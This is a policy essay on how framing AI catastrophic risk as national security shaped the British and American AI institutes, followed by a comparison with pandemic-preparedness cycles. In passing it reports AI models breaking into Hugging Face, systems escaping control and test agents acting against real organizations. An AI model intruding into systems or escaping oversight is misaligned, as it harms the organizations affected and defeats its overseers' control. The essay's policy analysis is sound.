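Presenting work on catastrophic risk as national security has protected some of it, more in Britain than in the US. The British institute put "security" in its name in 2025. Its funding has since grown, and it still publishes research on weapons, hacking and loss of control. In the US, security arguments persuaded an administration hostile to regulation to test AI models for hacking skills, but the NSA now makes the main decisions about those tests in secret, and work on loss of control has gained little. Neither government has visibly used the framing to address the slower danger of AI concentrating power in a few hands.

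### How an issue becomes a matter of security

*Securitization* means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures and secrecy become acceptable. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998), which examines how governments come to treat a danger this way, whether or not it is real.

The process starts when someone with authority, such as a minister, declares a threat to the existence of something people value, usually the state. An audience, which can be the public, legislators or generals, then has to accept the claim. If they do, the government can take emergency measures that normal rules would forbid, such as suspending rights or withholding information. If they don't, the declaration was only a "securitizing move". Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out that traffic accidents kill far more people each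 year than terrorists do, but only terrorism has served to justify mass surveillance and war.

Wæver's 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* argued for treating fewer issues as security matters. He had developed the idea while studying communist Eastern Europe, where rulers could call almost any contact with the West a threat to order and then suppress it. Western governments that wanted change tried to reassure those rulers, so that people could argue about human rights as part of ordinary politics. Wæver's formula was "less security, more politics". In ordinary politics, people can see the evidence, dispute it and bargain over what to do.

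Wæver accepted that responsible people will occasionally have to securitize an issue "in order to block the worst" (quoted in Hansen, 2012, *Reconstructing desecuritisation*). Some critics of the Copenhagen School, as Wæver and his colleagues are known, go further and want governments to treat climate change as a security emergency because ordinary politics has moved too slowly. Supporters of security language for AI make a similar argument.

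#### Threats, risks and humanity

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to 25 American documents and statements from government, technical organizations and the press. They found two ways of talking about AI and security. In one, speakers name an enemy and call for urgent, exceptional action. In the other, they describe a hazard that officials must manage indefinitely, like flooding.

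Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded passages in US policy documents. In Biden's 2023 executive order, about 20% of the codes concerned regulation and under 2% concerned militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, about 3% concerned regulation and 11% concerned militarization. That report also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that an agency's mission explains much of the difference. They also found more threat language under Trump's first administration than under Biden, but had too few documents to be sure of the pattern.

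Biden's order used milder language than Trump's order of June 2026 but demanded more of companies. It made them report their largest training runs, while Trump's left them free to refuse the new tests and ruled out licensing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard reporting rules like Biden's as normal politics, since drug makers and airlines follow similar ones. The contrast is imperfect because Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for mobilizing industry. Still, it suggests that whether a government compels companies doesn't have to depend on how close it comes to declaring an emergency.

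A third group of speakers presents AI as a threat to all humanity. Buzan and Wæver call this "macrosecuritization", and the best-known example is the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied earlier attempts to unite the great powers against threats to humanity and concluded that the attempts failed mainly because governments put their own power and security first. Sears still used security language, and Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, credits him with breaking new ground by embracing it on a global scale.

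### The case for the framing

Even critics of security language agree that it gets attention and resources. Wæver quotes Buzan's remark that national security has "enormous power as an instrument of social and political mobilization", then argues against using that power for environmental issues.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, defended the American version when Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute in June 2025. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports Carson's statement that the institute's "core mission" would continue under the new name, and that this reflected support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. He approved of the focus on security flaws and testing. His view fits the pattern in Congress, where bias testing had become partisan but a Republican and a Democrat jointly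 proposed mandatory evaluations of advanced AI.

Security also matches duties that governments already accept. Ministers can want hospitals protected from hackers without believing in AI risk. Law firm McDermott's analysis *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* traces how far security concerns moved the Trump administration toward government involvement in AI. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to AI, and that December he set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Six months later he signed an order for government tests of new models. The tests are voluntary, but they involve the government more than anything he had signed before.

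The national-security framing may have done less to protect this work than events did. An administration that had seen what Anthropic's Mythos Preview could do might have wanted hacking tests however advocates described them.

Measures that a country takes for its own security can also protect everyone else. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears AI-assisted bioweapons and makes developers limit what their models reveal about biology, or tightens checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Either measure would make the work harder for terrorists anywhere. Measures against a rival can have wider benefits too. If American companies guard their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to keep them from China, criminals will also find them harder to steal. National measures can also come before cooperation, as when governments gave up biological weapons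 programs, partly for their own security, before they negotiated a treaty against them.

#### Did the label save the institutes?

Supporters can cite the fact that both institutes outlived a change of government, but the American case is better evidence than the British one. The British institute survived the Conservatives' defeat in July 2024 with "safety" still in its name, and was renamed only seven months later. The only comparable change since then was Andy Burnham's arrival in 2026, and he belongs to the party that chose the new name. The American institute was losing people in early 2025, when the administration included it in mass firings, and Lutnick's renaming gave it a place in Trump's program.

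But Lutnick chose "standards" rather than "security" for the name, which may protect the office in a different way, by making its work seem too technical to argue about. Hansen describes how this could happen with HIV/AIDS. If there were an affordable cure, governments could call the disease a management problem and so keep its funding out of political debate. She worries that this approach hides real choices. Someone still decides that a standards body will test for chemical risks and not for bias, and few voters will hear about that decision.

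### What the framing costs

#### Evidence that nobody outside can check

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published comments on the text of the June 2026 order the day after Trump signed it. One of them, James Sanders, found the classified benchmarks unusual. He noted that evaluators often keep test questions secret but routinely publish their results and methods, even for tests of hacking ability. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the NSA has chosen a fixed or rising threshold for a "covered" model. A fixed threshold would cover more and more models as developers improve them, while a rising one would cover only the very best.

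Protect Democracy's lawsuit has revealed only a little of the secret US AI evaluation framework. The government released 132 pages of records in September 2026, but Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the framework had been revealed "very partly". He also complained that Trump was denouncing AI regulation while practicing it in secret. By contrast, ABC News observed, federal officials publish the crash-test data behind their car safety standards.

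Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helped testers attack a power grid would help attackers too. But that risk doesn't justify withholding the overall score or the rule for deciding which models count as dangerous.

Secrecy can also make a policy hard to reverse. Hansen points out that people might want to return an issue to ordinary politics if they had the facts, but securitization lets officials withhold those facts. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) makes a related argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. People resist claims that a technology is an existential threat when their own work with it contradicts those claims. If a government moves advanced development into classified programs, fewer people will have that experience, and the government's claims will be easier to accept.

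#### A rival to beat

Security officials usually have an opponent in mind, and for American AI policy that opponent is China. A government that fears China may test its models more carefully, but it may also decide that the delay is too risky. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that racing makes governments less cautious and agreements harder to reach. They suggest that in an extreme case, a country might bomb a rival's data centers to stop it from gaining a decisive lead.

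The rivalry with China probably explains why the US center now publishes evaluations only of Chinese models. Senator Ted Budd argues for publishing evaluations because they show where China trails, but that argument gives officials no reason to publish a bad result about an American model.

#### Military use

Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that the British institute would investigate the dangers of military AI, but feared that its shallow tests would instead lead to such systems being deployed too early. Nobody has shown that the tests have had this effect.

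Events in the United States add support to her concern. The Pentagon used a security label, "supply chain risk", against Anthropic, a developer that wanted limits on military use. In his comments on the order, Caleb Withers of CNAS expects companies to remember that dispute when they decide whether to join a voluntary testing scheme. Military interest can also bring funding for safety research. Trump's 2025 action plan, for example, proposed a defense program on understanding and controlling AI. But a defense department funds research on control because it wants to deploy the systems, so it has less reason to fund research that might show they shouldn't be used at all.

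### Four risks compared

| Risk | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | **Money:** £130 million for two defense projects. **Access:** by agreement with companies. **Publication:** frequent | **Money:** no increase for the center. **Access:** agreements with five companies, plus early access under the June order. **Publication:** mostly on Chinese models; benchmarks classified |
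| Biological and chemical misuse | **Money:** £165 million for biosecurity. **Access:** by agreement. **Publication:** continues | **Money:** no increase for the center. **Access:** by agreement; not covered by the June order. **Publication:** DualChem results and a draft guide on measuring uplift |
| Loss of control | **Money:** £27 million for alignment, with partners. **Access:** by agreement. **Publication:** research and a public letter to the prime minister | **Money:** no increase for the center. **Access:** not a named purpose. **Publication:** guidance on incidents during training and testing |
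| Slow concentration of power | No named program | No named program |

The British institute's additional £120 million, which the Treasury did not divide by risk, could support work in any of the first three rows.

#### Cyberattacks

Security language suits hacking better than any of the other risks because there is an attacker, the damage can be sudden, and governments already employ people to prevent it. In the US, the security framing brought a presidential order within weeks of Mythos Preview's arrival and a promise of earlier access to models, but not much money. The order gave new duties to the cybersecurity agency CISA, which had lost about a third of its workforce since 2025, according to Michelle Nie's comments on the order. She also notes that Trump's budget for 2027 would cut the agency's funding by a further $707 million.

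Her colleague Vivek Chilukuri doubted that early access would help the rural hospitals and local utilities named in the order, because many have barely adopted the security practices of ten years ago. Finding a flaw protects a hospital only if someone there can install the fix. Britain at least paid for defense as well as testing.

#### Biological and chemical misuse

Trump's order doesn't cover models that help someone make a biological weapon, the standard example of a catastrophic risk. Sanders noted the omission without explaining it. The order probably leaves this out because Mythos Preview had alarmed officials about hacking, and no comparable event had alarmed them about biological weapons.

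Biology and chemistry benefited from being left out, because the US center still leads the government's unclassified work on them and the public can read more about it. These risks have had fewer exceptional measures in the US, and work on them has stayed more open to outside checking. They may have received less attention as a result, since no president has ordered agencies to set a danger threshold for biology within 60 days, as Trump did for hacking. In Britain, the Treasury gave biosecurity more money than it gave the institute, and as far as anyone outside can tell, this did not move the subject behind a classified threshold.

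#### Loss of control

Several of Wæver's warnings about calling environmental damage a security threat apply well to loss of control over AI. Security policy deals with deliberate opponents, but pollution is mostly unintentional. The security label also suggests a centralized response by the state, which may lack the relevant knowledge. And people who think in terms of "us" and "them" look abroad for the cause and overlook their own part. The most likely source of an uncontrolled AI system is a domestic company run by people who don't want to lose control of it.

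The early-access scheme in Trump's order covers only models that a company plans to release to outside partners. Sanders pointed out that companies also use models internally, for example in research, and that the scheme might encourage them to keep more models in-house. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face the following month was still unreleased. After further reports of systems escaping control, Trump asked the companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to ABC News.

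The British institute's alignment grants show that a security institute can still work on loss of control. The name probably did little to help, because the subject had been in the mandate since 2023 and senior staff already cared about it, but the name did no obvious harm either.

Some failures of control will look enough like attacks for any security agency to notice. Hugging Face's engineers, for example, had intruders in their systems, regardless of who or what had sent them. A gradual failure would be harder to fit into a national-security framing. For example, officials might rely on AI advice for so long that nobody can tell when it is wrong.

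#### Slow concentration of power

AI could let a small group gain control that nobody else can check. A president might no longer need soldiers and civil servants to cooperate if AI systems did their work. A company might run so much of an economy that its regulator couldn't risk a dispute. Either could happen legally and over many years, without an event anyone would call an attack.

Security framing is a poor fit here because it usually protects the state, which may be the one gaining power. Wæver writes in his essay that something becomes a security problem when elites declare it to be one. Leaders who benefit from AI have no reason to declare themselves a security problem, and a security agency would have to investigate the government it works for. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that a deeply securitized AI policy could justify mass surveillance to stop people from building dangerous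 systems.

Trump's order may already have given a few companies more power. Under it, developers and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who get early access to powerful models so they can find flaws in their own software. Chilukuri objected that this could let a handful of American companies help decide which businesses, and even which foreign countries, are secure. He noted that Canada, Australia and New Zealand, all close intelligence allies of the US, had received access to Mythos only that week.

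The security label only partly explains the neglect. The British founding paper of 2023 did not name the problem either, and the closest Biden's order came was to list stifled competition among AI's harms. The British institute's studies of persuasion and overreliance are relevant to parts of the problem. A competition authority, a court or a parliamentary committee would probably be better placed to study all of it, because these bodies are more independent of the executive.

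### Why one word had different results

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares AI policy in the US, the EU and China. It argues that similar talk of threats leads to different policies because each government passes the threat to institutions with their own habits and duties. The explanation also works for Britain, which isn't one of the three cases. Kyle put the word "security" in the name of a civilian institute that already had a large budget and a research program. Lutnick's center had about a dozen staff when it started, and its new tasks mixed national security with promoting American companies.

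Britain has a powerful signals-intelligence agency too, GCHQ, so the NSA's existence doesn't explain the difference. British ministers could have given GCHQ the leading role but chose to keep a public role for the institute. They may have wanted the influence that comes with published research, since Britain has few frontier developers through which to shape AI. The White House has a different interest, because most of the leading developers are American and a bad published result could hurt a company that the president wants to beat its Chinese competitors. Neither government has given these interests as its reason.

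Britain also funded its institute far more generously from the start, when both institutes had "safety" in their names, so the label can't by itself explain why the British one could do more in 2026.

This is why an office's survival is poor evidence about its work. When Carson welcomed the American renaming, he told lawmakers that their challenge was to give the center "sufficient resources and authority". Seventeen months later it still had $10 million a year, and the NSA decided which models had dangerous hacking abilities. Daniel Remler of CNAS called it "a mystery" that the center, given its experience, had not become at least a co-leader of the tests in the June order. He also doubted that an intelligence agency's approval would reassure allies about American AI. The center remains open and its staff still test models, but the British institute's blog is probably a better source of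 public government findings on the newest American systems.

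## What does pandemic preparedness before COVID-19 show about offices for rare risks?

Before COVID-19, the American and British governments built up their pandemic defenses after a scare and let them run down in the quiet years that followed. Public health specialists call this the "cycle of panic and neglect". The cycle continued after COVID-19, and by mid-2025 the White House office that Congress had created because of the pandemic had no staff.

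AI institutes are exposed to the same cycle, because the worst disasters they try to prevent are rare and nobody can see the ones they stop. Their one advantage is that AI systems cause smaller incidents often enough to keep politicians interested. The UK institute's budget has grown during a period of alarm, but pandemic budgets also grew in such periods, so the growth is weak evidence of lasting support.

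### How American defenses ran down

Many federal agencies deal with epidemics, so someone at the White House has to coordinate their work. Presidents have repeatedly created an office for this, usually at the National Security Council (NSC), and then closed it or let it empty.

| Year | Change at the White House | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton set up a health security office at the NSC | Worry about bioterrorism |
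| 2001–02 | George W. Bush closed it, then restored the function | New president, then the anthrax letters |
| 2009 | Obama folded it into other units | New president |
| 2014–15 | Obama appointed an Ebola coordinator, then abolished the post | Epidemic in West Africa, then its decline |
| 2016 | Obama's NSC had a new global health security directorate | Criticism of the Ebola response |
| 2018 | Trump's NSC dissolved the directorate | Staff reorganization |
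| 2021–23 | Biden restored it and opened a second office required by Congress | COVID-19 |
| 2025 | Both offices lost their staff | New president |

Offices opened after outbreaks or attacks, and most closed after elections. A new president might cut an office that seems to have nothing to do at the time simply to reduce staff, not out of hostility to public health.

Preparedness fell short despite warnings. In May 2017, Ron Klain, whose post as Ebola coordinator Obama had abolished, told an expert panel that Trump's security team would probably have to talk to the president about "a catastrophe of historic proportions." *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021), by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, quotes the warning as prescient.

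Funding shrank more gradually, and no single cut was large enough to cause a scandal. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress gave the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention about $940 million for 2002 to help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies. By 2020 the yearly amount was $675 million, roughly half as much after inflation. A similar program for hospitals fell from about $515 million to $276 million over much the same period.

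During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the government shipped about 85 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that protect health workers, from the national stockpile and never replaced most of them. The stockpile had around 12 million in March 2020, when officials estimated that a severe pandemic lasting a year could require 3.5 billion. Its managers had money to spend, but for much of the 2010s nearly half of their annual budget of about $500 million went to one company's anthrax vaccine.

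Some cuts had reasons other than neglect. The PREDICT program, which the US foreign aid agency launched in 2009, spent about $200 million looking for animal viruses that might infect people. It trained laboratory staff in dozens of countries and found more than a thousand new viruses, including coronaviruses. Its funding ended in September 2019, a few months before doctors in Wuhan noticed a new pneumonia. The agency said that the program had completed its planned ten years and that a successor was coming. Some virologists had also doubted that cataloging viruses would show which one would spread among people, and PREDICT gave no warning of COVID-19. A government could reasonably have moved the money from PREDICT to masks, but the US government didn't.

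### Was the 2018 change a closure or a merger?

In May 2018, John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, dissolved the NSC's global health security directorate, and its head, Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer, left. CSIS's *Health Security Downgraded at the White House* noted that this happened a day after the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed an Ebola outbreak, and that the directorate had been created because of mistakes over the previous Ebola epidemic. The Hill's *Trump official overseeing pandemic readiness exits* reported that no remaining senior official worked only on global health security. An NSC spokesman said the administration would address the subject "with the same resolve under the new structure."

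Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate from 2018, called the charge that the White House had closed its pandemic office "specious". Morrison (2020), in *No, the White House didn’t ‘dissolve’ its pandemic response office*, explained that the NSC had combined three directorates, on arms control, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health, because their work overlapped. The NSC's staff had quadrupled since the Clinton years to nearly 400, and Obama's officials had agreed it was too large. The combined team then wrote a national biodefense strategy and coordinated the American response to Ebola in Congo.

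The staff list partly supports him. In January 2019, KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed NSC directors for medical preparedness, biological threats and global health. Beth Cameron, who had led the old directorate under Obama, acknowledged that biological experts remained but argued that losing the office had "contributed to the federal government's sluggish domestic response", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office*.

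Morrison is right that most of the work continued. Cameron's best point is that seniority matters, because a director for biological threats who reports to someone also responsible for nuclear proliferation has to compete for that person's attention, and a new virus abroad may get less of it than a missile test. It is impossible to establish whether this caused deaths in early 2020, since the government also had a faulty coronavirus test and a president who played down the danger, and an office with direct access to him might not have changed either.

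### Exercise Cygnus

The British government rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016. About 950 people took part, from ministers to local emergency planners. The final report found that the UK's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Peters, in *Lloyd*, reported evidence to the Covid-19 Inquiry that Whitehall then withheld the lessons from local government, which would have had to run much of the response. The Guardian published a leaked copy in May 2020, and the government released the report that October.

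By 2020, officials had completed only eight of Cygnus's 22 recommendations. One reason was that in 2018 and 2019 civil servants had to plan for shortages of food, fuel and medicine in case Britain left the European Union without a deal. The Inquiry concluded that this work had taken priority over the Cygnus recommendations, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, argued that the Brexit planning also taught his department how medicines reach hospitals, and that this prevented shortages in intensive care in 2020. Both claims can be true, since planning for one emergency often produces skills that are useful in another. But the Brexit work wouldn't have produced the plan for social care that Cygnus had shown to be missing.

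Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the Inquiry, published her first findings in July 2024 in *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024). She headed part of the chapter on learning from exercises "A lack of action" and criticized the government for preparing mainly for influenza. Among other measures, she proposed a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body for preparedness, according to NEN's *Governments 'failed citizens' with flawed pandemic planning*. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* adds that each government would have to set out its findings within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. Those deadlines address the main failure after Cygnus, when officials correctly identified the weaknesses but ran out of time and attention to fix them.

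### Did preparedness make a difference?

In October 2019 the first Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by their ability to deal with epidemics. The US came first and the UK second. By the end of 2020, each had recorded more than 1,000 COVID-19 deaths per million people. New Zealand, ranked 35th, had recorded 25 deaths in total, and Vietnam, ranked 50th, had recorded 35.

The index complicates the argument that the 2018 reorganization is to blame for the American death toll. It ranked the US first 17 months after the directorate closed, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which employed Cameron, helped to produce it. Either one White House office matters little to a country's preparedness, or the index measured the wrong things.

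The second explanation has some support. The index gave credit for laboratories, plans and laws, but leaders may not use them. One comparison of 177 countries found that people's trust in their government and in one another was associated with lower infection rates, while preparedness scores were not. But raw death counts are also a poor test, because rich countries have older populations and count deaths more completely. When epidemiologists, including some involved in the index, adjusted for age and undercounting, higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality, though the US still did worse than its score would predict. Capacity therefore probably helped on average but did not guarantee a good outcome in any particular country. Hallett's second report, on political decisions during the pandemic, came out in November 2025, and she still maintained that better preparation would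 have avoided some of the financial, economic and human harm, according to NEN's *COVID verdict*.

### Why politicians let preparedness lapse

The best-known evidence on the incentives comes from American floods, storms and fires. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in the country's roughly 3,100 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They counted payments after a disaster as relief, and work such as flood control and contingency planning as preparedness. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

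They modeled the vote share of the president's party in each county as

*V* = *county* + *year* + *b*1·*D* + *b*2·*R* + *b*3·*P* + *b*4·*V*previous,

where *D*, *R* and *P* are disaster damage, relief and preparedness spending over the three years before the election. Each is the logarithm of one plus the dollars per person. The *county* term absorbs permanent differences, such as a county that always votes Republican or often floods. The *year* term absorbs national conditions. What remains is whether a county favored the president's party more than usual when it had received more money than usual.

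Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. In a version of the model that also accounts for earlier preparedness spending, the coefficient on relief, *b*2, was 0.454. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person therefore brought the party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, because 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77. One extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

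#### What a dollar of preparedness buys

Healy and Malhotra then estimated the value of the preparedness spending that voters were failing to reward. A 1% increase in this spending over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per term, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The extra spending was about $6.7 million, so each extra dollar saved about $7.37.

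Levees and plans continue to help after that term, but they wear out, and money saved later is worth less today. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4% annual interest and 6% annual depreciation, which come to 17% and 26% over four years. The value of all future savings is then

7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15.

This figure is an average for past projects. The next dollar would probably save less, because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. The figure also comes from natural disasters and can't be applied to pandemics or AI, where there are too few past events to estimate a return.

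#### Cash, attention and visible prevention

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic in their study's title, but some of their results suggest a less harsh judgment. Voters responded no more to spending in the year before an election than to spending over three years. Relief payments to individuals won votes while collective relief, such as clearing debris, did not, so voters may simply have been rewarding cash. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the study can't show whether voters would reward preparedness spending if it were paid directly to them.

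A large disaster can make voters care about prevention for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named flood defenses as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2% called hurricane protection their top concern. The wording of the two results differs, but probably not enough to explain such a drop.

Healy and Malhotra mention airport security after September 11 as a likely exception, since every passenger sees it. Another possible exception is Project Impact, a 1990s program that gave 57 communities grants to prepare for disasters together with local businesses. The Democrats' vote share rose 1.9 points more there than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000, though other differences between the communities could explain this. The Bush administration canceled the program on the day in 2001 when an earthquake hit the Seattle area,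 where the program was later credited with limiting the damage.

#### Voters say they want prevention

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) used surveys to challenge the idea that voters don't value prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% said they would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% said the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, gave similar results.

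They also described hypothetical governors seeking reelection, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief. Raising spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising it on relief. Results from real ballots are consistent with this. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82% of the disaster prevention measures that state legislatures put on the ballot, compared with 75% of legislatures' measures on all subjects, although the 82% is based on only 11 measures.

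The two studies are compatible. Healy and Malhotra measured votes in elections where few people knew what had been spent on levees, while Gilens and colleagues told people about the spending and then asked for their opinion. If both are right, prevention goes unrewarded because it isn't publicized. Politicians also seem to misread the public. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes research in which state legislators typically thought that people cared more about help after disasters than about preparing for them. A legislator who believes this has little reason to advertise prevention, so voters don't get the chance to reward it. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short, one of the survey's authors, tells officials "you are wrong" if they expect voters to punish such spending.

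Neither study explains the White House closures very well, because a directorate of a few people costs almost nothing and no president closed one to pay for flood relief. The studies better explain why a president could safely close a directorate that hardly any voters knew existed.

### What happened after 2020

When Biden took office, he asked Cameron to rebuild the NSC directorate. In 2022 Congress created an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which opened in August 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general. At its peak in 2024, the office had 15 staff by one account and about 20 by another. Including other White House staff, as many as 30 people worked on biological security by the end of Biden's term, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026).

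Trump did not abolish the new office, which the law requires, but he left it without staff. Think Global Health reported that the last employees had left by the end of June 2025. Gerald Parker, who led the NSC's small remaining biosecurity team, resigned in July. Former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. The people who filled in included an Air Force doctor, someone from the research organization Rand who worked part-time, and a junior fellow without a security clearance.

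The effect on policy was visible within a year. Trump had set an August 2025 deadline for new rules on how companies should screen customers who buy synthetic genetic material, a basic safeguard against homemade pathogens. The rules still hadn't appeared in August 2026. Officials also missed the deadlines for new guidelines on research that makes viruses more dangerous, but released them that summer.

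The administration disputes this account. It called Biden's screening policy inadequate and said it had been working on a stronger one for over a year. A spokesperson told NOTUS that three White House councils were handling preparedness together (*The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*). Morrison made a similar argument in 2020, but this time there is far less evidence that experts remained. In *How Donald Trump Can Fix US Biodefense*, Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, instead blames Biden, who he says underfunded and mismanaged the stockpile. Spending held up better than staffing. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that federal biosecurity spending peaked in 2024 and fell only slightly in the first year of Trump's second term, though he has proposed further cuts.

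After a period of neglect, the White House turned its attention back to pandemics in the summer of 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in Congo, record measles cases and hantavirus on a cruise ship. In early July it put a health official, Sara Brenner, in charge of the pandemic office and appointed a second specialist at the NSC. A former official told NOTUS that nobody could run the pandemic office "as an army of one". About five months later Brenner became acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post*. It is unclear who, if anyone, now runs the pandemic office.

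Britain has moved more steadily. In autumn 2025 it held Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic rehearsal so far. Cygnus was a serious exercise too, so the problems officials have fixed by 2028 will be better evidence of preparedness than the rehearsal itself.

### How far the comparison holds for AI institutes

#### What they share

No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale of a pandemic. A minister who closed the UK institute's biology team would probably see no consequences before the next election, like the officials who didn't replace the masks. An institute also can't point to its successes. If testers warn a developer that its model gives useful advice on toxins, and the developer fixes the problem, the public sees an ordinary product launch.

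The survey evidence suggests that publicity would help, because people can't reward protection they haven't heard about. Secrecy therefore hurts the institutes as well as outsiders. The British government kept the Cygnus report to itself for about three years while most of its recommendations went unfinished. The White House has chosen more secrecy, but the UK institute published its letter on loss of control within days of sending it, which will make the letter harder for Andy Burnham or a successor to ignore.

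The third similarity is that more urgent work can displace preparation for rare risks. Civil servants who were meant to act on Cygnus spent their time on Brexit, and an AI institute has urgent work whenever a company releases a model or a minister wants a briefing. The UK institute's move to the Cabinet Office has brought it closer to the prime minister, but it may also have made it easier to borrow the institute's staff for a crisis unrelated to AI.

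#### Where they differ

The biggest difference between pandemic risks and AI risks is how often something goes wrong. AI risks are in the news every few months, so a minister can't easily forget about them. In 2026 alone, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, agents in one of the UK institute's own tests acted against real organizations, and American officials were frightened by what new models could do to computer networks. In biosecurity, seventeen years passed between the anthrax letters and the 2018 reorganization, with only occasional alarms.

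These reminders are mostly about hacking, though. British planners had prepared for influenza because it was the pandemic they knew, and then a coronavirus arrived. Frequent cyber incidents could similarly lead an institute to concentrate on the kind of failure it has already seen. There are signs of this in Washington, where new models' hacking skills prompted a presidential order within weeks, while the gene-screening rules were a year late. Officials have since begun to focus more on biology, including in a series of briefings with OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

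AI also changes faster than viruses do. An N95 respirator keeps for about five years, and a good plan for distributing it lasts longer. A test of a model's abilities may be too easy for the next model, so an AI institute has to keep building new tests. A flat budget like the US center's therefore harms an AI institute more than it would harm a stockpile. A shortage of masks can go unnoticed until a pandemic, but an AI institute's decline should be easier to notice because it will start failing to test major releases.

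Commercial support could protect the institutes in a way it never protected state health departments. OpenAI already supports more funding for the US center. But the stockpile also had a commercial supporter, the maker of the anthrax vaccine, which had good reason to defend its share of the budget. Nobody with comparable influence defended the masks. If developers become the institutes' main defenders, the tests that survive a budget cut could be the ones developers value.

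The UK institute's extra £120 million may prove to be the clearest departure from the pandemic pattern, but pandemic budgets have also risen sharply at times like this. When bird flu alarmed governments in 2005, Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic, and Congress provided about $6.1 billion over the following year. Some of that money bought the respirators that the stockpile shipped in 2009. Replacing them would have required more money after a pandemic that had turned out milder than expected. Ministers will face a similar decision the first time they set the UK institute's budget after a year without a serious incident.

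## Does work on one kind of risk take capacity from the other?

Warnings about catastrophic AI risk don't seem to make the public care less about present harms, but an institute with a fixed budget still has to choose which to work on. How much it loses by choosing depends on its size and on how many tools the two kinds of work can share.

Arguments about "distraction" often combine three claims. The first is that public attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to harms such as bias and misinformation, the second is the reverse, and the third is that any one institute has a fixed amount of staff and money. Surveys and experiments can test the first two, but testing the third requires budgets and staffing records, which governments rarely break down by risk.

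### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning behind such complaints in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. According to this argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms because it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, shifts companies' public statements toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

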